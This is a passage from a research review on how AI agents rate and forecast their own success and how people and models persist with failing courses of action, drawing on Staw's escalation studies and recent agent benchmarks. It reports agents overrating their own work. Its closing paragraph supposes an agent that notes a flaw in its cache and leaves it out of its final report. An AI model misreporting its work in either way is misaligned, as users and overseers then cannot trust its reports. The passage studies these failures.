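GPT favoured its own patches by 23 points, and Gemini also favoured GPT's patches, by 19 points. These preferences may reflect the quality of the patches, not self-preference by GPT, since GPT's patches passed more often than Gemini's over the full 100 tasks (35 against 22 per cent).

The judges were overconfident in all four conditions. Compared with those full-sample success rates, GPT's estimate for Gemini's patches was about 29 points too high, and Gemini's estimate for GPT's patches was about 56 points too high. Since both models badly overrated code they hadn't written, self-serving bias can't be the main explanation for these results. A general leniency towards plausible code fits them better.

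However, this check can't rule out a self-serving bias in other settings. The judge was always a fresh instance with no record of writing the patch, so a patch was its "own" only in that the same model had produced it. An agent that rates its work at the end of the conversation in which it did that work might show a further bias.

There is some evidence that a fresh instance forecasts about as well as the agent that did the thinking. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had six newer models read recent research papers, propose small follow-up experiments and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold that the agent had set. A fresh instance of the same model saw the paper and the proposals but none of the agent's reasoning. Over 415 experiments, the proposing agents' forecasts were not measurably more accurate than the fresh instance's. (A different agent ran the experiments, so these were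 not forecasts of the agent's own performance.)

### Showing a model its failures

Another possible explanation is that models lack information about how often they fail. Barkan and colleagues tested what happens when models get this information. They offered each model nine contracts in a row for short programming tasks. Success on an accepted contract earned a notional dollar, and failure cost one. They chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one, and they told it the result of every contract it accepted.

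After eight contracts, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50 per cent on average. Like the Waterloo students, the models had access to their past results but made too little use of them.

Some models changed which contracts they accepted. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. At these stakes, a contract is profitable on average if the chance of success is above 50 per cent, so Barkan and colleagues infer that models like Sonnet 3.5 are averse to risk. The same behaviour would appear if the stated chances were higher than whatever estimates guided the decisions. Still, stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts a model would accept.

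Training a model on outcomes can make its stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model on simulated household chores and rewarded it when its stated confidence matched how the attempt turned out. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it did the chores no worse than before. It learned mainly to recognise which chores it would fail, and was still worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore.

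### Has the gap narrowed?

Kaddour and colleagues tested models from late 2025 on a small sample of coding tasks, and Gemini succeeded only 22 times. Later studies of stronger agents mostly report smaller gaps between predicted and actual success rates, but none repeats the test. The gap can also shrink without improvement in self-assessment. If a model always predicts an 85 per cent chance of success, its gap is 50 points when it succeeds 35 per cent of the time and 10 points when it succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

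Something like this seems to explain part of the difference between models in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which asked three models for their chances of success on command-line tasks before they started. On the easier of two benchmarks, the large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and the small models Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B by 22 and 38. Adding these gaps to the success rates of 73, 55 and 42 per cent gives average predictions of about 86, 77 and 80 per cent, so the predictions varied much less than the success rates. On one task, GLM and Qwen both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen never solved it.

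The same arithmetic may explain why one model underrated itself. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents that had rebuilt a program to score their own work out of 100 in the same session. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently rated itself too high. Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 points too low, but its programs averaged about 97 per cent, while those of the two older models averaged 60 to 65. A habit of answering about 85 would produce both errors, and would resemble the older models' habit of forecasting an hour and a half for almost every job. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol scored only 7 and 14.5 per cent, but both guessed around 70.

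Two studies suggest that newer OpenAI models are somewhat better calibrated, although the studies used different tasks. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.19 for GPT-5.5 on 46 command-line tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence on short programming tasks fell steadily as Claude models became more capable, but found no such trend in GPT or Llama models.

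Overconfidence also appears outside programming. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents looked for ways to forecast investment returns in simulated data. In runs where Opus concluded that it had found one, it gave its forecasting model an average chance of 59 per cent of beating a simple benchmark, and the model did so 41 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures were 69 and 48 per cent for Sol, and 66 and 35 per cent for Terra. These figures leave out runs where the agent reached a negative conclusion, so they don't show the gap over all runs.

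*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of recent agents. Fourteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, worked for hours on engineering tasks such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. They could test their work on some cases, but their final score depended on hidden ones. Afterwards, each model read the logs of its own runs and forecast the hidden scores. All fourteen models forecast too high on average, by between 13 and 40 points. Across all models, forecasts averaged about 47 and actual scores about 26, a gap of 21 points. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the score 80 per cent of the time, but did so only 55 per cent of the time.

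Some of this error may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They rejected tasks on which a leading agent already did well, so forecasts that were accurate for ordinary engineering work would be too high on this benchmark.

Most of the error came from the agents underestimating how much lower their work would score on hidden cases than on the cases they could test. They expected a difference of 5.5 points, but it was 18. In one task, they had to detect faulty bearings in machines they had never seen. Every attempt got a perfect score on the practice data, which came from other machines, but most of that performance disappeared on the new ones.

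The models were better at comparing their own attempts. From every eight attempts, Cole and colleagues picked the one with the highest forecast chance of success. This gave 41 per cent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given.

In half of the runs, the agent named a risk that its work would not carry over to new cases, yet the forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the rest. The researchers also gave finished runs on two tasks another hour and told some of the agents to keep a change only if it did better on the practice cases, the same cases that had misled them earlier. Those agents left their work unchanged more often, but their hidden scores were no higher than those of agents given a neutral instruction.

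## Staw's investment exercise and its replications

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) tested whether having chosen a project affects a person's decision to put more into it when it starts to go badly. His 240 participants were business students, and each played a financial executive at a company with falling profits.

The student first read ten years of financial figures and gave 10 million dollars of research money to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The student then saw one of two versions of the scenario's next five years. In the good version, the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining. In the bad version, the chosen division had declined further while the other had improved. Each student was assigned a version at random, so the results had nothing to do with how well the student had chosen. The student then divided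 another 20 million dollars between the two divisions in any proportion.

Other students never made the first choice. They read that another executive had made it, saw the same good or bad results, and divided only the 20 million. Staw had the students who did make the first choice write their names on every page to strengthen their sense of responsibility. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) point this out in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, for which they ran the exercise with a language model.

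These are the average amounts, in millions of dollars, that Staw's students gave to the division that had received the first 10 million:

| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | 13.07 | 9.18 |
| Another executive had chosen it | 9.43 | 8.35 |
| Difference | 3.64 | 0.83 |

Students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it 13.07 million, about two thirds of the money. Students who inherited it saw the same figures but gave it only 9.43 million, so the difference of 3.64 million is the effect of having made the choice. The 13.07 million alone wouldn't show escalation, because a student might reasonably think that a struggling division needs research money most.

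Staw's claim that failure makes responsible people commit more also depends on the right-hand column. If people simply liked their own choices, they would favour them by a similar amount after good results, but there the difference was only 0.83 million. The claim therefore rests on the gap between the two differences, 2.81 million, which statisticians call an interaction. This was the weakest of his main results. If responsibility had the same effect after good and bad results, chance alone would produce an interaction that large about once in fifty experiments.

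### When to carry on

The exercise has no correct answer, because nobody can work out from the case how much either division would earn with more money. In other situations, a decision maker can at least estimate the return. Suppose a firm has spent 8 million on a machine that doesn't work yet, and another 2 million would give it a 50 per cent chance of a working machine worth 6 million. The expected return on the new money is 0.5 × 6, or 3 million, which is more than 2 million, so the firm should carry on. It will lose money on the project even if the machine works, but its expected loss is smaller than if it stopped now.

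If a failed test then cuts the chance of success to 30 per cent, the expected return falls to 1.8 million and the firm should stop. Neither calculation includes the first 8 million because it is a sunk cost, meaning the firm cannot recover it whatever it does next. A manager who carries on at 30 per cent to try to recover that money is escalating. It would be the opposite mistake to stop at 50 per cent because the project has already lost too much.

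Although the cost of past failures should not count, the failures themselves are evidence about what will happen next. In oil drilling, for example, every dry well adds to the sunk cost and also makes it less likely that the field contains oil. Suppose a field has a 50 per cent chance of containing oil, and if it does, each well has a 40 per cent chance of striking it. A well costs 1 million and a strike is worth 10 million (all figures invented).

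| Dry wells so far | Chance that the field has oil | Chance that the next well strikes it | Expected profit from the next well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | +1.0 million |
| 1 | 38% | 15% | +0.5 million |
| 2 | 26% | 11% | +0.1 million |
| 3 | 18% | 7% | −0.3 million |

Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), in *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, gave petroleum geologists scenarios in which one to four dry wells had already been drilled. The geologists became less willing to invest as the sunk costs mounted, which is the reverse of what a simple sunk-cost effect predicts. The money already spent may still have influenced them, but they may have given more weight to the geology. The result shows that people with relevant expertise can respond to clear bad news by cutting back.

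Staw's students had much vaguer feedback. Five poor years might mean the division was hopeless, or that 10 million had been too little. People may escalate mostly while they are still working out what early failures mean. In versions of the exercise with several rounds of decisions, participants tended to invest more right after the first bad news and cut back later.

### Why people might carry on too long

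Staw explained this as self-justification. Someone who abandons a failing project admits to having chosen badly, whereas investing more money might still prove the choice right. A person who inherited the project has nothing to justify, so this explanation predicts the pattern in his table. A similar bias may affect how managers judge their staff. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites research in which raters gave overly favourable assessments of employees they had been responsible for hiring.

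If sunk costs themselves make people persist, the amount already spent should matter, whoever spent it. Staw's exercise can't test this, because the first investment was 10 million in every group. However, the same paper on anger and confidence describes a review of over 160 studies, which found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already put more money or time into something. Past spending can also change what people believe about a project. In questionnaires, people who had already paid for a project rated its chance of success higher than those who judged the same project without having paid. Courses in economics didn't reduce the sunk-cost effect.

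For most people reporting on their own work, the sunk cost is mainly time. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) used 821 American participants to repeat earlier experiments that had found a weaker sunk-cost effect for time than for money. They again found a difference between time and money in the first experiment. So the large effects in studies about wasted money may not carry over to a programmer who has spent three weeks on a failing rewrite.

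Money spent is also easy to confuse with nearness to completion. A project that has used nine tenths of its budget is often nine tenths finished, so someone who keeps funding it may be thinking about how little remains. This can be rational even if the whole project never pays for itself, as with the machine, because when most of the cost comes at the start, a small final payment may bring a large return. To separate the effect of money spent from that of nearness to completion, an experimenter has to vary the amount spent while holding the remaining work constant.

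Loss framing offers a different explanation for escalation. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people take greater risks to escape a loss than to increase a gain. A manager who stops a failing project makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of breaking even. On this explanation, escalation depends on whether the manager sees the situation as a loss.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) describes two earlier tests with somewhat different results. In an experiment by Rutledge, groups of three decided whether to put more money into a failing project, and responsibility had a stronger effect when the figures were described as losses than when they were described as savings. In another study, which used hypothetical investments, framing mattered only when people had little information about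 the context.

People may also avoid quitting because they dread finding out that the project would have worked. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues tested this in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), using a story about waiting for a bus with 568 people. In the story, some had bet ten dollars that the bus would come soon, while others had taken over the bet from a friend. Some would learn whether the bus came even if they withdrew, and others would not. Neither difference changed how willing people were to continue, although a 2007 study had found that both did.

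The last explanation is concern for reputation. Persistence may benefit the person even when it is bad for the project. Charles Dorison and colleagues reported in 2022 that observers placed more trust in decision makers who escalated than in those who didn't. Employees who know that others will see quitting as a sign of unreliability have a reason to carry on besides protecting their self-image. Self-serving explanations raised the same distinction between private and public motives, and Staw's design can't separate the two either, since a student who signs every page may be thinking of the reader.

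### Running the exercise again

The 2025 paper by Dhanda and colleagues includes the closest replication of Staw's experiment. They registered their plan in advance, used the same case and financial data, and collected answers online from 400 Americans in 2018. The amounts are again in millions of dollars, out of a possible 20.

| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The participant had chosen the division | 8.41 | 11.49 |
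| Another executive had chosen it | 6.99 | 9.02 |
| Difference | 1.42 | 2.47 |

Here too, participants gave more to divisions they had chosen. The overall difference was about 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 in the original. A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary, and was about 5 million here. But almost everything else about Staw's pattern changed. Participants gave more after good results than after bad ones, and those who had chosen a failing division gave it less than half of the money.

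The interaction did not replicate. Responsibility made a larger difference after good results than after bad ones, the reverse of Staw's finding, although chance could easily explain the reversal. The closest thing to escalation in these data is the difference responsibility made after bad results, which was 1.42 million, compared with 3.64 million in Staw's study. With about 100 people in each group, the 1.42 million difference is roughly twice its standard error, so on its own it is borderline significant.

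Dhanda and colleagues treat the overall effect of responsibility as support for self-justification. This interpretation is hard to accept because the effect is at least as large after success, and someone whose division has just returned to profit has nothing to excuse. The effect looks more like a general tendency to stick with one's own choices.

In an earlier attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek and colleagues (2021) tested 365 people and found no evidence of escalation. Participants invested more in the more promising projects. Skill with numbers and a habit of reflecting before answering didn't predict who would escalate, which is unsurprising if there was little escalation to predict. Dhanda and colleagues suggest that translating the materials into Polish may have affected the outcome.

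Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the exercise using the standard methods of experimental economics. They varied whether the participant was responsible for the first investment, whether the news was good or bad, and whether the news came with a financial gain or loss. People responded differently to bad news when it came with a loss and they had made the investment themselves. This is the most favourable of the newer results for Staw's idea, and it suggests that responsibility and loss may need to occur together to produce the effect. An exercise in which nobody can lose anything might then produce a weak effect or none.

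Earlier studies had already raised doubts about the effect. Singer and Singer (1986) ran only the condition in which people choose a division and get bad results. Nobody appeared to escalate, since some participants cut the division's money and others split the new money about evenly. But without a group that inherited the choice, they couldn't tell whether responsible people gave the division more than others would have. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, compared conditions and found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but neither was necessary for it.

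### Is it responsibility or preference?

Staw's comparison has another weakness, which would remain even if every replication had succeeded. Students who made the first choice picked the division they thought was better, while students who inherited a choice often got the division they would have rejected. The two groups therefore differ in their beliefs about the divisions as well as in their responsibility for the first choice.

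Suppose everyone gives 12 million to the division they prefer and 8 million to the other, regardless of earlier results or who made the first choice. People who made the first choice themselves will give 12 million to the division they chose. If half of those who inherited the choice prefer the division they were given, that group will give it 10 million on average. The 2 million difference would look like an effect of responsibility, even though nobody felt responsible. It would appear after both good and bad results, much as in the 2025 replication.

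A study that Doerflinger and colleagues describe measured people's preferences for the initial option and found that they fully explained the effect of responsibility. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues also found that people who preferred the initial option escalated more, but the effect was too small to account for the whole effect of responsibility.

Sleesman and colleagues also compared experiments in which people made the first decision themselves with those that only told people they had made it. If preference were the main cause, escalation should be stronger when people made the decision themselves, because nearly all of them prefer the option they chose. They found no difference in escalation between the two kinds of experiment. But Doerflinger and colleagues point out that this is also a problem for the responsibility explanation, because people should feel more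 responsible for a decision they made than for one they only read about having made.

To get better evidence, Doerflinger and colleagues used a card game with real money, in which they could calculate the chance of winning at every step. In their first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds of simplified poker against a computer. At each stage, they either invested points to reveal another shared card or quit and kept their remaining points. Each card cost twice as much as the one before. In half of the rounds, the computer made the first one to four investments before the player took over.

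Players were more likely to keep investing after their own earlier investments than after the computer's. They also invested less often when they were likely to lose. In two further experiments, the researchers measured whether players had wanted to make the initial investment. Wanting to make it and seeing the outcomes described as losses both increased reinvestment, but responsibility still increased it independently. Players even reinvested more after their own choices than after an algorithm's optimal choices, so better starting positions can't explain their persistence.

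The remaining responsibility effect is smaller and less specific than Staw's. People tend to favour a course of action because they chose it, and the card game shows this with money at stake. The evidence that failure strengthens this tendency is much weaker. Staw's original interaction and Martens and Orzen's results with financial losses support it, but a larger replication found no such interaction and another replication found no escalation at all.

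### Handing the decision to someone else

If people favour their own choices, an organisation could give the next decision to someone who didn't make the first one. Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross recommended this, based mainly on experiments with students. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested the advice in a working organisation. They found conditional support for separating the first decision from the later one, but none for reducing the risk that comes with a project's failure, which Staw and Ross had also recommended.

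A new decision maker can also quit too early. In the card game, players who were not responsible for the earlier investments were more likely to quit a round that was worth continuing. Similarly, the observers who predicted when Waterloo students would finish their work avoided the students' optimism but were too pessimistic. A company that always replaces the manager of a struggling project may therefore stop some projects that it should have finished.

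Once a new manager decides to continue a project, they are responsible for that decision and may begin to defend it. Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt examined changes of responsibility in two experiments in 2022. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The first experiment found no evidence of "temporal stability", which apparently means that the benefit of the change didn't clearly last.

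Another approach keeps the same decision maker but has them defend how they made the decision (process accountability) rather than its results (outcome accountability). They can then stop a project without having to call the original choice a success. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several methods of reducing escalation, and process accountability became a standard recommendation.

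That recommendation has not held up well. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could in 2021 and did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability, and FORRT lists the replication overall as failed. Asking managers to explain how they reached a decision may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as exposing a bad estimate of the remaining cost, but there is now little experimental evidence that it stops them from escalating.

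## Language models in the investment exercise and agents that keep to a failing approach

Staw's exercise consists of text and numbers, so a researcher can give it to a language model almost unchanged. Barkett and colleagues did this with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, in four studies with 6,500 trials in total. The first study kept Staw's design, and in half of the trials a predecessor had made the first choice. These are the average amounts, in millions of dollars out of a possible 20, that the model gave to the division that had received the first investment:

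| | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen it | 4.65 | 14.41 |
| A predecessor had chosen it | 5.18 | 14.19 |
| Difference | −0.53 | 0.22 |

The students in Staw's study gave the most money to failing divisions that they had chosen themselves. o4-mini gave the least to failing divisions that it had chosen, and mostly followed recent results. In every condition, it gave the division with the better recent record between 14.2 and 15.4 million of the 20 million, regardless of who had chosen that division.

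Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment". Backing the recent winner is clearly not escalation, but it can't be shown to be rational, because the exercise has no correct answer.

The model even cut funding slightly more when it was responsible for the failing division. The gap of 0.53 million is statistically reliable because the model's answers varied little, with a standard deviation of about 1 million compared with about 5 million for people in the 2025 replication. But responsibility may not explain the gap. The responsible model's prompt included a warning that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment, which could account for the slightly larger cut. The prompt for the model that inherited the choice had no such warning.

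The model may also have recognised the test. Staw's experiment is a standard example in writing about decision-making, and the prompts kept its original dates of 1967 and 1972. A model that has learned the experiment's lesson might avoid escalating here but still escalate in an unfamiliar situation.

In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who proposed either to reinvest in the division funded earlier or to switch to the other one. In 500 trials, it never backed reinvestment in a failing division. However, the paper reports that it backed only 12.6 per cent of proposals to move money out of a failing division, but 85.8 per cent of proposals to move it out of a successful one. A model that follows recent results should do the reverse, so either the adviser's role changed its behaviour a great deal or there was a scoring error.

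### A second agent, or a role to play

In the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding, always after bad results from a division they were responsible for. They escalated in 46.2 per cent of trials when one agent was the vice president and the other only an adviser, and in 99.2 per cent when they were equals.

The difference is striking, but it's not clear what the two rates measure. The paper gives no rule for what counts as escalation, so an even split might count the same as giving everything to the failing division. Its table also lists the average share that went to consumer products as 0.462 for the hierarchy and 0.992 for the equals, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Two groups of that size with those shares would average about 0.73, but the paper's overall average is 0.487.

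The study also had no pair that inherited the first choice. Something about talking as equals probably changed the decision, but without that comparison the study can't show that an earlier commitment was responsible. Two agents told to agree may simply accept whichever proposal comes first.

In the fourth study, o4-mini received a long prompt casting it as a vice president of finance who had championed one division for over twenty years. The division was declining while its rival gained. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, his reputation and job were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. Asked to divide 50 million dollars between the two divisions, the model gave the declining one 68.95 per cent on average, and at least 60 per cent in 97 per cent of the 2,000 trials.

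Barkett and colleagues treat this as escalation caused by identity and pressure, but the model may simply have written what a man in that position would do. The prompt asked it to weigh the choice as a leader facing sunk costs, reputation management and questions of professional identity, which comes close to describing the expected behaviour. The allocation might not be a mistake for the character, because someone whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to keep funding it.

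Comparing the first and fourth studies also supports the role as an explanation. In the first, o4-mini made the earlier choice itself and cut the money after bad results. In the fourth, it only read that its character had made the earlier choice. If commitment to its own decisions were the cause, the first study should have produced the stronger effect. But the fourth study added money worries and a threat to the character's reputation, so the studies differ in more than who made the choice.

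The study compared the allocations only with an even split, which an unbiased model would not necessarily choose. A better baseline would be the allocation the model makes from the same financial figures when it plays an executive with no ties to either division. The experimenter could then restore the long history, the stock options and the family troubles one at a time. The experimenter could also ask the model, outside the role, which division deserves the money. If it recommends the rival but funds the failing division in character, its judgment of the divisions is intact and the role explains the allocation. If it favors the failing division both times, the story has affected its judgment too.

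The 2,000 trials add less certainty than their number suggests. At least half of the answers were either 64.61 or 83.60 per cent, since the lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60. The trials all used one prompt, so they show how the model responds to that prompt but not to a differently worded story.

### Filling nets

A better test of persistence would have a correct answer and let the player build up something that it loses by quitting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, adapted such a game from research on people. The player tries to fill as many fishing nets as possible, each with a single kind of animal. Every turn brings new offers of crabs, octopuses and fish. Taking more of the same animal adds to the net, while switching to another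 empties it. The offers sometimes change suddenly, so the player can do better by abandoning a half-full net of crabs for a run of large offers of fish.

The researchers used a tree search, a program that looks ahead through possible future turns, to calculate how much better or worse it would be to abandon the current animal than to stay with it. A player's indifference point is the value of abandoning at which the player is equally likely to stay or switch. For an ideal player, it is zero. A player with an indifference point of 3 persists too long, because switching has to be 3 units better before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. A player with a negative indifference point quits too early.

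| | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

GPT-5 persisted longer than people. Gemini and Qwen persisted too long by about as much as people did. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments to imitate human participants, gave up too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 persisted the most and has no row in the table because it hardly ever switched. It kept its first animal throughout 30 of its 40 runs and switched only once in each of the other ten.

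The tree search accounts for how full the net already is, so being nearly finished doesn't inflate these figures for persistence. This avoids a problem in many studies of sunk costs in people. But the game doesn't show why a player persists. A player might be reluctant to waste the animals already collected, misjudge the value of the new offers, or just tend to repeat the last choice.

The paper's main experiment suggests that Claude's behaviour was mostly repetition. The experiment is a game in which the player repeatedly chooses one of six potions to brew and guesses its recipe. Switching potions after a failed attempt wastes nothing from that attempt. Claude still chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93 per cent of the time, although it got the recipe right on only 7 per cent of turns. People repeated their choice 54 per cent of the time and were right on 40 per cent of turns.

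GPT-5 also repeated its choice 93 per cent of the time, but usually because it had found a recipe that worked. When the newer GPT-5.4 played the game through a web page, it tended to repeat both potions and ingredients whether or not they had worked.

Molinaro and colleagues also told some of the models to act as university students taking part for course credit. This did little to make their choices more like people's, so giving a model a human role does not automatically make it behave like a person. But the student role, unlike the executive role, gave the models no reason to prefer one option.

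### Agents that repeat failed actions

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to get stuck. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested over 15 models in environments whose rules the models had to discover. In one, the agent has to turn on a set of lights, but each switch works only when certain other lights are on or off. In another, it has to get a software project running, even though installing one package can remove or change others.

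The researchers read the records of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model overall. They counted these problems, and a run could have more than one:

| Problem | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Too little exploration of other possibilities | 38 |
| Failure to use information found earlier | 27 |
| Repeating invalid actions despite clear negative feedback | 13 |
| Inability to plan | 2 |

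Repeated invalid actions appeared in 28 per cent of the failed runs. Models that spent more of their actions in unproductive loops also succeeded less often. Xu and colleagues counted an action as part of a loop if the agent repeated it immediately in the same situation and made no progress.

Agents may loop because they don't understand the rules. When the researchers told Gemini the rules of the lights task, its success rate rose from 44 to 100 per cent. An agent with no other ideas may press the same switch again because nothing in its context points to a better one.

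The software around the agent may also have contributed. To save space, it kept the agent's past actions and the feedback on them but removed its earlier reasoning. An agent could work out why a switch had failed, have no record of the explanation at the next step, and try the same thing again, as a person working from such a log might.

### Settling early

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called "in-context locking", in which an agent holds on to its first patterns or assumptions and explores only a narrow range of familiar actions. The agents in the study had to discover hidden rules, such as how traits pass between generations of an alien species, by running dozens of experiments. After reading the agents' records, the researchers identified locking as one of two root causes of failure. The other is that a model may lack a necessary ability,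 such as reasoning or memory.

As statistical support, they measured token entropy in one model, GLM-4.5. Entropy is high when the model gives similar probabilities to many possible next pieces of text and low when one is much more likely than the rest. Entropy fell during the runs in all three environments, then rose slightly when the agent wrote its conclusions. Locking would make the agent more predictable in this way, but so would learning the rules or getting used to the format of the tool calls. To show locking, the fall would have to be steeper in runs where the agent held on to a wrong idea.

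In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked inside a model for signs that it settles early on an approach. They had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, answer 100 questions ten times each by searching for documents. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the network. When the hidden states were more similar across a question's ten runs, the number of steps in those runs tended to vary less (correlation −0.35).

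This shows that repeated runs can converge before they finish, but not that they converge too soon. Runs that find the same documents will resemble one another, and the correlation disappeared when Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text the runs had retrieved. It was also absent on the harder half of the questions. The hidden states did not clearly separate questions that the model usually got right from 21 on which it mostly gave the same wrong answer. Because the method compares separate runs, it can't show whether an agent in any one run ignored evidence against its first interpretation.

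The researchers also told the model at the third step to commit to a strategy. The length of its runs varied 28 per cent less than with a neutral instruction of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8 per cent, compared with 90.2 with the neutral instruction and 92.3 with no added instruction. In this test, encouraging commitment made the agent more predictable without clearly changing its accuracy.

### Stopping too soon

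Agents can also abandon work they could have finished. In one version of the *UltraHorizon* tasks, agents had to run a fixed number of experiments before submitting an answer, while in another they could stop at any time. On a task about how hidden rules transform strings of letters, all five models used far fewer tool calls when they could stop early. Qwen3-235B went from 99 calls to 25, and its score fell by 6.4 points.

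Models sometimes scored higher when they stopped sooner. On the genetics task, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from 71 to 12 and did slightly better, though it scored poorly both times. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about half as many calls and gained around 4 points. Luo and colleagues found that requiring GLM-4.5 to take more steps didn't reliably help. Its score on a grid puzzle peaked at 125 steps and then fell.

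*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks where some tools stop working. An agent has to answer questions about shops and orders by finding the right tools among 1,665. The researchers replace some of the useful tools with ones that return an error, return nonsense (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund), or do a related but different job. At least one route to the answer always remains.

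GPT-5.4 answered 51.9 per cent of the questions correctly when no tools were blocked, around 30 per cent when one route remained, and 11.4 per cent when the only remaining route was the longest one. Every task was still solvable, but accuracy alone doesn't show why the agent failed. It might have given up too easily, relied on a bad tool and answered wrongly, or kept trying a blocked route until it used up its 100 turns, which would be over-persistence. Liu and colleagues found that agents were especially vulnerable when a failure produced no explicit error message, which suggests that some of them never detected that they needed another route.

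To count surrenders, a researcher would have to find the runs in which the agent stopped with turns remaining and said it could not finish. Even then, stopping might be reasonable, because the agent doesn't know that a route exists. Its confidence would be a poor guide to when to stop, because in the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell about as much during successful runs as during failed ones.

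### Sunk cost or repeated text?

A programmer who spends a fourth week on a failing rewrite is probably influenced by the three weeks she has already spent. An agent on its fortieth attempt at the same fix might look similar for a different reason. When a language model's context contains thirty-nine similar attempts, another one is a likely continuation. This could happen even if the attempts had taken no time or effort and the agent had no stake in them.

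An experiment could separate the two explanations by stopping an agent partway through a failing job. The agent has 60 tool calls left and can continue with approach A or switch to approach B. The experimenter first runs both approaches many times from that point to confirm that B succeeds more often within 60 calls. The experimenter then changes one other thing at a time, keeping the files, the remaining work and the budget fixed.

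| Change | Prediction if sunk cost causes persistence | Prediction if repeated text causes it |
|---|---|---|
| State that A has already cost 400 dollars instead of 40, with the same log of attempts | More persistence | No change |
| Replace the log with a short summary of the same facts and costs | No change | Less persistence |
| Say that another agent made the attempts | Less persistence, if responsibility matters | Little change |

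Even if the stated cost affected the agent's choice, that would not show that the agent dislikes waste. The model could have learned from human writing that people who have spent a lot tend to carry on.

Claude's repeated potion choices show that a model can persist without any sunk cost. If a long record of past choices caused this repetition, shortening the record should reduce it. Molinaro and colleagues cut the visible history from as many as 188 turns to as few as 12, and the models' choices of potion hardly changed. But twelve turns may be enough to sustain the repetition if they all show the same choice.

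Shorter histories may help in longer tasks. In the software environment of *OdysseyArena*, Gemini's success rate was 65.8 per cent with a history of 200 turns, 70.0 with 150, 76.7 with 100 and 70.8 with 50. But much of this variation could be chance. Runs in that environment stop at 120 steps, so if a turn is one step, the 200-turn and 150-turn settings were equivalent and should have given the same result.

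Luo and colleagues tried clearing the conversation whenever it neared the model's limit and having the agent reread its notes. They report that this worked better than allowing more steps. Clearing old text might break a repetitive pattern, but it would also help an agent that had too much to read. The notes could also preserve the original mistake if the agent had written down its first wrong theory as a fact.

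### Doubts about an approach the agent continues

An agent's persistence with a failing approach matters more when the user doesn't know about it. Suppose an agent is speeding up a database query by adding a cache, a store of recent results. Halfway through, it writes that the cache will probably return outdated prices, but it finishes the cache anyway. Its final report could describe the work accurately, without overclaiming, and still not tell the user about the problem the agent had already noted.

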